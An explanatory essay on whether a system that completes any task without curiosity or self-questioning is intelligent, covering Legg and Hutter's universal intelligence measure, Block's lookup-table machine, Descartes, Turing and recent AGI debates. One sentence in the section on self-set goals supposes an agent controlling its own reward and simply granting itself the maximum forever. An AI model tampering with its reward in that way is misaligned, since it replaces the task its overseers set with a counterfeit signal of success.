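# Is a system that completes any task without curiosity or self-questioning intelligent, and what is it useful for?

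## The case and the distinctions it needs

People who ask whether a machine is intelligent may want to know what it can do, or what sort of mind, if any, it has. In humans, the two are usually linked. Someone who can prove theorems, fix software and plan a journey has nearly always learned to do so by being curious and by doubting some of their first answers. A hypothetical machine can have the same abilities without curiosity or self-questioning.

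The system in this case, called the uncurious system below, completes any task it gets, but it has no curiosity and never questions its answers, its instructions or itself. A task is a goal set from outside, with some way of telling whether the system has met it. Curiosity means the wish to find things out for their own sake, not the looking and asking that this wish produces.

A hypothetical assistant runs on an office computer. In the morning its owner tells it to book a train and a hotel for a conference in Lyon. After lunch she has it repair the program that sends out her invoices, and in the evening she gives it a lemma she has been trying to prove for a month. It completes all three tasks correctly. Between requests it does nothing. It would not look into why the lemma was so hard, or whether a related one is false, even if she left it switched on for a year.

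Some researchers want a system close to this. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) start with the goal of a system that "can solve any solvable task" and that people can direct toward any particular task. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that equals or beats people at almost all mental work.) Their stated goal doesn't mention curiosity. *Task AGI*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a machine that carries out human orders of limited scope, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a genie, and contrasts it with a "Sovereign" that pursues long-term goals by itself. The uncurious system resembles the genie, but a genie may ask its user what an order meant, and the definition allows it to be curious.

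Critics sometimes describe existing AI in much the same terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) says that AI systems "do not act unless instructed" and lack intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. It says such motivation would lead them to reduce uncertainty or collect missing information. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

### Language models, agents, benchmarks and reward

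A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and take actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage as exposure to billions or trillions of examples, from which the model learns a broad base of information.

That later stage includes reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The model produces an output and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. "Reward" is a technical word for the score and doesn't imply enjoyment.

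An agent is a system that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Today it is usually a language model with tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent runs searches, makes purchases or edits a program until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. If the test questions were in a system's training text, its score comes out too high, and readers cannot tell this from the score.

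### Three readings of "any task"

How much the uncurious system lacks depends on how much "any task" takes in.

On the fixed-list reading, "any task" means any task on a list that somebody has already drawn up, here booking, coding and proving. A pocket calculator completes every task on its own list, and nobody finds its lack of curiosity puzzling. A benchmark is also a list of this kind, and a system can score perfectly on it yet be unable to do a task just outside it. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes up a distinction by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, that testing task by task suits specialised systems, while general ones need tests of underlying abilities, since a system can succeed at a particular task without the competence the task was meant to reveal.

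The checkable reading is wider and covers anything that a person can specify and whose result a person can check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to verify, and a team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can see whether the site works. Where checking is fast and objective and takes few resources, developers can turn the check into a reward and train on it at enormous scale. Wei concludes that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His reasoning about training is persuasive. He also notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved, but this is weaker evidence about other tasks because, as he says, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular.

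A task can also enter this class when someone creates an answer key or a good set of tests for it. Other tasks stay outside for years because their answers take so long to check. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does a population any good takes a very long trial.

The unrestricted reading of "any task" includes requests such as "find the flaw in this request", "tell me which of today's answers is most likely to be wrong", and "propose a question worth asking, and then answer it". The owner sets these goals, and there is some way to tell a good result from a poor one, even if it is slow and people argue about it. To complete such tasks, a system must do what inquiry consists of, which is to find where knowledge runs out, pick a gap that matters, gather evidence and drop ideas that fail. It must also be able to criticise its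 own work, since the owner can ask it to. So the uncurious system must have the ability to inquire and to criticise itself, and can lack only the motive to do so unprompted.

A system without curiosity may still look things up unprompted when a task requires it. Nobody tells the assistant to check whether the last train to Lyon runs on a public holiday, but a booking made without checking may fail, so a system that reliably completes the booking will check. Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a machine may need to behave as curiosity makes humans behave, and can do so because the behaviour serves its goal. The uncurious system leaves out only the inquiry that no task calls for. The stipulation that it completes any task does seem to need one exception, the order to become curious. Obeying that order would change what the system wants, so it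 would no longer be the uncurious system under discussion.

Researchers already ask machines to propose a question worth asking. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent a written procedure and one broad area, societal problems that open data can help to study. The agent had to list recent technologies, look for fields where someone could not make a judgment without them, write at least twelve candidate questions, discard those that failed a set of checks, send the best five to another model for criticism, and choose one. In all five reported runs, it then carried out the study and finished a paper with no research advice from a person. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop.

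A human still chose the area, and that choice mattered. In an early trial with no area and no procedure for choosing, the agent listed two candidates, picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. In a later trial, 7 of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage and caching, the same limits that the instructions had placed on the run. Fujimura changed several things between trials, so they are not controlled comparisons. Still, they look like the work of a system that can formulate questions on request but has no particular preference about where to look for them.

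A system can propose research questions without proposing good ones. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at about 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. Originality probably doesn't explain the low rate, because when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, those that resembled no human paper did worst. Some of the models were small or old, including Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the figure doesn't set an upper limit on what the best systems can do. The uncurious system would not fall short in this way, because by definition it can complete any task.

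The ability to choose interesting problems is also hard to test quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes this ability in its definition of research taste, but fixes the problem in advance and measures how efficiently a model experiments on it.

A motive can be hard to tell from a standing order. If the owner instructs her assistant to find something worth investigating every morning and investigate it, an onlooker might well call it curious. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models three times each with no task. All 18 runs produced activity. In seven, the agent set itself projects, such as designing a new algorithm modelled on ant trails; in four, it ran experiments on its own thinking; and in the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature. But the opening prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration", with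 instructions to choose what to explore, and a loop restarted the model after every response. This setup amounts to a standing order, so the runs show what models do with a very loose instruction but leave open whether anything in the models would have started the activity without one.

### Four kinds of self-questioning

"Never questions itself" is as vague as "any task". It can refer to at least four activities, and a system may do one without doing the others.

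One form of self-questioning is noticing errors during the work. A coding agent runs its program, reads the failure message and edits the code. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) counts this trial and revision as a feature of intelligence in both people and machines. If the uncurious system never did this, it would have to get everything right the first time, even when a website crashed halfway through a booking. It is more natural to suppose that the system corrects itself whenever the task requires it, and only then.

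Estimating confidence is a different skill. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) separates producing a correct answer from monitoring whether the answer is correct, and notes that a model with fewer right answers but accurate warnings is often more useful. In practice, the experiments in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that the confidence language models stated had essentially no relation to their accuracy at first. Further training substantially improved the match in all ten models.

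A system can also check an instruction for faults. Suppose the owner asks for a hotel in June, but the conference is in July, according to the programme in her inbox. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests to recommendation systems, sorts such faults into premises that are flawed, missing, unverifiable, infeasible, conflicting or unsafe. A system may repair the request or answer conditionally, ask for clarification, refuse, or do nothing useful about the fault.

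A model that can correct a false claim may still not do so unasked. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Knowing but Not Correcting* by giving eight language models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine writing task. GPT-5.1, since superseded, corrected 96.3% of the claims when given them alone and 10.0% inside the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 99.0% and 68.3%. In a smaller model whose workings the researchers could inspect, the false words registered as almost equally surprising in both settings, so the task had not hidden the error. Part of the drop is obedience, because the task wording discouraged unsolicited comment. Even so, the models differed widely under similar wording, and all of them were able to correct false claims.

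The last activity is examining one's aims, which means asking whether a goal is worth pursuing even when the order is clear and feasible. An assistant that checks instructions will catch the wrong month, but only one that examines aims would ask whether the owner should fly to a fourth conference this year, or whether it should help send an invoice it has reason to think is fraudulent. *Intelligence and Comprehension*, an essay published by O'Reilly, treats something like this as part of intelligence, which it describes as including "the ability to decide not to sit when someone says 'sit.'" On the unrestricted reading, the uncurious system could write an excellent critique of the owner's aims if she ordered one, but it would never refuse an order because of that critique.

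### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

Showing that a system can do all four of these things does not establish that it feels anything. *Autoreflection* (2026) treats drawing inferences about one's own state as an observable property, the kind researchers look for when they test whether a magpie recognises itself in a mirror, and recommends this approach as an "antidote to metaphysical speculation". The approach is a sensible way to keep speculation out of the observations, but it does not show whether the magpie or the machine has experiences, which is the question about consciousness.

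Public argument often conflates consciousness with intelligence. Meyer (2026), in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, reports the physicist Roger Penrose's view that AI "lacks consciousness" and should be called "artificial cleverness" because it imitates the output of intelligence without the insight. Meyer thinks this complaint amounts to "unlike me, it does not understand". Penrose's step from "not conscious" to "not intelligent" works only if intelligence requires a kind of insight that only conscious beings have. Someone who uses "intelligent" to describe what a system can do could agree that AI lacks consciousness and still reject his conclusion. Whether a system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, is a separate question.

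Some definitions of intelligence seem to exclude a system without curiosity or self-questioning. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) requires learning, adaptation and self-monitoring, by which it means measuring and regulating over time how well the system's actions connect with their results. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) requires invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment, and says chatbots have "no needs and no curiosity". The system can monitor itself whenever a task requires it, so how badly it fails the first definition depends on whether that definition requires the capacity for self-monitoring or the habit of it.

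Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a similar clash in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported it. He did the scoring himself and nobody has repeated it, but the scores don't affect his main point that more evidence of ability will not by itself reconcile definitions that measure different things. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, luccogzest compares the question with "Is this organism alive?", which is a reasonable question in conversation, though biology advanced by explaining metabolism and heredity instead of debating the word.

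The uncurious system raises several of these more tractable questions. Is success at every task enough for intelligence, or does it also matter how the system reaches its answers and how much experience it needed to learn its skills? Could any system become this capable without curiosity at some stage of its development? If it can inquire whenever it is told to, what does it lose by never wanting to? Does it matter that nothing is at stake for it? The owner in the example has a more practical worry about how much of the questioning she will now have to do herself.

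## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The shortest argument that the uncurious system is intelligent has two premises. The first is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and the second is that the system achieves every goal anyone gives it. If both are true, the system is intelligent, and more so than any human. The first premise doesn't include curiosity or self-questioning, so anyone who thinks intelligence requires them has to reject or add to that premise.

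The second premise is true by stipulation, but whether it supports the argument depends on what "any task" means. If it means any task on a fixed list, the premise gives no support, because three errands are not a wide range of environments. If it means literally every task, the premise requires more than intelligence, because some tasks also take luck. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Any sensible player would say yes by then, while a dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed, given what it knows. The uncurious system is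 therefore best understood as completing every task that can be completed with the information it has or can get.

### Descartes, Lovelace and Turing

The idea that breadth is the mark of a mind is much older than computers. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a lifelike machine from a person. The first was conversation. He thought a machine might cry out when touched in a particular place, but would never arrange its words to fit whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was range. A machine might do many things as well as or better than we do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine's parts, he argued, need a particular arrangement for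 each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for every situation in life.

The uncurious system passes both of Descartes's tests. Neither test measures curiosity, so he would have had to credit the system with reason or give up the tests. His reason for thinking that no machine could pass also no longer holds. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single arrangement of parts that can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a coded description of that machine.

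In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a conversation test he called the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. Easwaran thinks it is natural to read Turing as saying that intelligence is behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, which is close to the first premise.

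Turing answered an objection from Ada Lovelace that closely resembles the present case. She wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that her lack of evidence for machines that could do more did not show that such machines were impossible, since a machine might learn. He also considered the complaint that machines never do anything really new, and answered that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them. Another version of the complaint is that machines never take us by surprise, but Turing said they often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

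These are good replies, but they address only one meaning of "originate". A machine can originate something by producing what nobody had before, such as a proof of the owner's lemma, or by starting work that nobody asked for. Turing defended machines in the first sense. He said little about the second, and his game doesn't test for it, because the judge asks the questions and the machine only has to answer.

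### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter arrived at the first premise by collecting psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looking for what they shared. The common features were an individual dealing with an environment, a goal to succeed at, and situations the individual could not have foreseen. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

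Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out some of what earlier definitions included. Alfred Binet, who helped to devise the first modern intelligence test, included "initiative" in his. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", which assumes somebody who wants something. Legg and Hutter respond to definitions that list particular capacities by arguing that their own covers any capacity an agent needs to reach its goals. That is a fair answer for planning or abstract thought, but their definition covers initiative only where it helps with the goal at hand, and Binet may have meant more than that.

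To turn the sentence into mathematics, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent sends back an action. The reward is how the agent finds out what the goal is, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. Legg and Hutter chose this method because they did not want to assume that every agent understands language. The measure is then

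Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit. Υ is the weighted sum of V(π, μ) over all environments in E, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

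Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on a measure weighted this way.

A simplified version with three environments shows how the sum works. The specialist performs perfectly in the simplest environment and poorly in the other two, while the generalist performs fairly well in all three.

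| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.575 | 0.7 |

The specialist's total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575, and the generalist's is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the specialist were perfect in C instead of A, its total would fall to 0.275. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, is roughly in that position. Chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. By Legg and Hutter's reckoning, a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

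The uncurious system would score 0.875 in the toy case, the highest score any agent can get. Over the full set of environments, the highest score goes to AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined mathematically and that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, and no program can calculate K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts the formula as a definition but calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. This section uses the formula to state the first premise precisely enough to show what that premise leaves out.

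Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not take motive into account. If a curious system and an uncurious one took the same actions after every possible history, they would be the same π in the formula and have the same score. If curiosity ever led the first system away from the most rewarding course, its score would be lower. An agent can still benefit from exploring without being curious. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by about 936 to 900.

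Legg and Hutter knew that their definition left out much of what people associate with minds. When people asked them about consciousness, creativity or emotion, they replied that these matter to their project only to the extent that they measurably affect performance. They would presumably say the same of curiosity and self-doubt. Judging traits by their effect on performance is a reasonable way to choose what to build, but it doesn't settle what everyone else means by "intelligent".

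They also considered an agent with no objective. They said such an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. The office assistant has no objective between requests. Since the first premise defines intelligence as an ability, being idle does not make the assistant less intelligent.

### The claim that machines already qualify

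In a February 2026 comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, all at the University of California San Diego, applied this kind of reasoning to real systems. They started from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They required breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They concluded that current language models have both.

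Johnson, reporting for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four held that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and they thought it unfair to demand the third, since very few people reach it. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, not by the material it is made of.

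The article responds to the objection that language models lack agency. It concedes that they do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but it argues that "intelligence does not require autonomy." It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. It adds that humans happen to have both intelligence and autonomy, but that autonomy bears on moral responsibility and is not part of intelligence.

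If that is right, doing nothing between requests does not stop the uncurious system from being intelligent. But Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought the reply much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and he notes that saying the two are distinct does not show that one can exist without the other.

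Conner is right that the article asserts more than it argues, but the oracle is meant as a counterexample, which needs only to be convincing. How convincing it is depends on what people imagine behind the answers. In the legend, a god with purposes of his own spoke through the priestess. If the answers came instead from an enormous list that someone had written beforehand, as in an example from the philosopher Ned Block, far fewer people would call the oracle intelligent, though it would be no less autonomous. So the example is convincing at least partly because of what people assume about how the oracle works. Human examples have a similar weakness. A consultant who works only on problems that clients bring is no less intelligent for it, but she still makes choices of her own outside work, such as what to read.

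In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) write that an "uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent" if it achieves its goals effectively. They class the ability to create new goals as a human property. Yet they also put motivation first among four requirements for intelligence, ahead of prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. These claims are consistent only because they use "motivation" to mean just a direction towards states that count as better for a given goal. In their thought experiment, a person sets the goals in conversation and the agent works out how to meet them. A system without curiosity has motivation in this sense whenever it has a task.

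### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the link between intelligence and goals but reject the single score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite being succeeds everywhere. Most human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and humans are worse than dolphins at echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no neutral way to list all possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count, so there is no neutral way to put every intelligent being on one scale.

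The toy calculation supports them. Kolmogorov complexity depends slightly on the programming language used to describe the environments. If a different language made the descriptions of B and C two bits longer and left A as it was, the weights would become 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The specialist would score about 0.52 and the generalist 0.475, so their order would reverse although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter reply that the differences are small for reasonable languages. That may be true for very complex environments, but the simplest environments carry most of the weight, and a difference of two bits matters for them.

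The uncurious system doesn't have this problem, because an agent that does as well as possible in every environment ranks first under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other idea applies to it more directly. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. The inward features they mention include how a system monitors itself for errors. They also treat the fact that AI gets its goals from its makers as one of the things that make it strange, not as a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

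Most of their examples of strangeness are odd failures, such as an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. The uncurious system has no such failures. It would be strange because it never explores anything or questions itself unless asked, and its users might take longer to notice that.

### Objections to the first premise

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) makes three objections to the definition in the *Nature* article. First, the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence. Second, it is too broad, since a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. Third, it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, rather than what intelligence is. Feser holds that intelligence essentially consists of forming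 abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

The circularity is a fault in the *Nature* wording, but Legg and Hutter avoid it because goals, rewards and environments can be explained without mentioning cognition. It is more doubtful that a definition has to capture an essence. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, says that defining intelligence is very different from defining gold. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that when scientists replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, the new concept is more or less satisfactory for a purpose, not strictly right or wrong. Zoologists made such a replacement when they adopted a concept of fish that excluded whales. On Carnap's view, "ability to achieve goals" may be an excellent definition for comparing machines but a poor one for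 deciding what a mind is.

Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. However astonishing the trick, we know that the magician has only simulated magic, because sleight of hand could not produce the real thing. Feser says that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning. The analogy works if we already know that intelligence cannot come from ordinary physical processes. That is true of magic by definition, but whether it is true of intelligence is the point in dispute, and most people who think that brains produce intelligence would not accept it.

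One reader asked what computers would never be able to do if Feser was right, and another, defending him, replied that his argument isn't about performance. If so, the argument applies to the uncurious system however well it performs. But it would apply equally to a machine that was curious and questioned itself, so it doesn't support the view that the uncurious system is unintelligent because it lacks those traits.

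Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a different objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They argue that a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system will cope with something new, partly because developers can train it to pass the test. They give the example of pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Nobody inferred that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. This is a strong objection to inferring general ability from test scores, but it doesn't apply to the uncurious system, which is stipulated to succeed at unfamiliar tasks. It is also dated as a description of real systems. The three discounted AI solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were obscure, and AI has since solved some of the most famous ones.

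Further success by language models would not answer the objection in *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*. Vannacci says that the *Nature* article wrongly treats people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. He argues that we have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour other than intelligence, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by a known mechanism that engineers built to predict text. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he thinks, we would need to see behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

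That condition looks impossible for a machine to meet, since its mechanism accounts for whatever it does. It would also mean that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have to conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Two explanations can both be true, as when a chess program moves its knight because of the state of its circuits and also because the move attacks the queen. Knowing how engineers trained a model also falls short of knowing how it works. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful."

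The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case from the same asymmetry, also in a Daily Nous comment. He says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. He does not ask for behaviour without a mechanism. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. So the same answer can be good evidence of intelligence in an unaided person and weaker evidence in a machine. This seems right as a rule about evidence, but it doesn't specify what the machine would have to be like inside for the inference to succeed, or give any reason to suppose that it would need curiosity.

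### Changing the standard after the machine succeeds

Defenders of machine intelligence have long complained about objections like these. They say that whenever a machine does something people had taken as a sign of intelligence, sceptics decide it never was one. Chess is the usual example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mentions a friend of the writer who thought that most people in 1995, if shown today's systems, would have called them humanlike in intelligence.

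The complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it is sometimes fair, but people can also change a standard because they have learned something. In 1950 it was reasonable to think that a machine able to beat a chess champion could do much else, because people who play chess well can. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess that well without having those other abilities. People could then conclude that chess had been a poor test of intelligence without changing their idea of what intelligence is. A change is more suspicious when a critic adds a condition only after a machine has met all the earlier ones, and can give no reason for it except that the machine fails it. Requiring curiosity would be suspicious in the same way if the only reason for it were that humans are curious.

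People who argue that machines are intelligent can also move the standard. Marcus and his co-authors accuse the *Nature* article of weakening the standard for AGI, which once meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article treats "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as the same. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do but later dismisses a requirement for a body as biased towards humans. Descartes's tests have an advantage here because he set them long before anyone had a machine to defend.

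### Definitions that require a system to set its own goals

Marcus and his co-authors say that the original standards for AGI included "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and that language models fall short partly because they lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of these standards. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent always receives its goal from outside, through the reward. Legg and Hutter considered letting agents control their own rewards, but rejected the idea because the perfect agent could then simply give itself the maximum reward forever. They require the agent to work out for itself how to reach the goal, which the uncurious system does.

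Other definitions require more. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, includes one from the AI developer Peter Voss, in which AGI must acquire knowledge autonomously and improve its own abilities "through self-directed learning". Conner proposes that general intelligence also includes forming new goals. Most prominent definitions do not require this much. Aguilera Briones sorted the ones he studied by what they count as an achievement, and choosing one's own goals is not among his categories: performing tasks, replacing paid labour, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a human profile on psychological tests, and learning new skills efficiently, as in the definition by the AI researcher François Chollet.

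Even the stricter definitions may exclude fewer systems than they seem to. The assistant already adopts goals its owner never mentioned when a booking depends on them, and it can teach itself a new skill when a task requires one. The uncurious system fails only a definition that requires a system to set the first goal in the chain itself. Anyone who holds that definition needs to explain why an equally good plan that was just as hard to find should show less intelligence when the goal came from someone else.

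## Intelligence as a matter of how answers are produced

The case for calling the uncurious system intelligent has so far rested on what it can do. But, as with the oracle, many people would stop calling it intelligent if they learned that it was reading its answers off an enormous list. Block built an argument on that reaction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### A machine that looks up its replies

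Block argues against the view that intelligence is a capacity for sensible replies. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than someone else. He defines this capacity by revising Turing's test. Human judges are unreliable, since a simple program can fool them and they might reject a thinking machine because its style seems mechanical. So Block removes the judge and supposes, as a concession to his opponents, that somebody can say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence. The revised definition requires a capacity rather than a record of success, because people who are paralysed or hide their abilities are still intelligent. By this definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

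Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour. He imagines a large, clever and well-funded team going through these sequences and keeping those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies in character, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The team records the resulting conversations on a tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour.

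The machine has the capacity for sensible replies, so by the definition it is intelligent, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that the capacity is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent, he argues, depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

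He thinks the argument extends beyond typed conversation. Suppose a robot's eyes took in pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper photograph. The robot could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour, so a team with enough time could record a suitable movement for each.

Block denies that this argument rules out intelligence in every machine people design. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems in general, he says, its intelligence will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

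### Redefinition and chauvinism

Block's critics could say that he has changed the meaning of the word. We ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do, and he has added a condition about what happens inside them. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, so he can copy the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board and then copy the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first. He continues this way, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop taking the moves as a sign of Jones's genius, without needing a new definition of intelligence.

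The story shows that our ordinary concept of intelligence lets us consider how a performance is produced. It doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent, because the machine has everything it needs inside it, while Jones has no ability of his own and can't play if one grandmaster leaves. Block recognizes this difference and illustrates it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the machine's tape never receive anything that anyone types.

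For Block, then, the machine is unintelligent because it does so little with the information it has. He adds in a note that copying is not itself the problem. The machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape and no programmer had ever existed, because its processing would be just as elementary.

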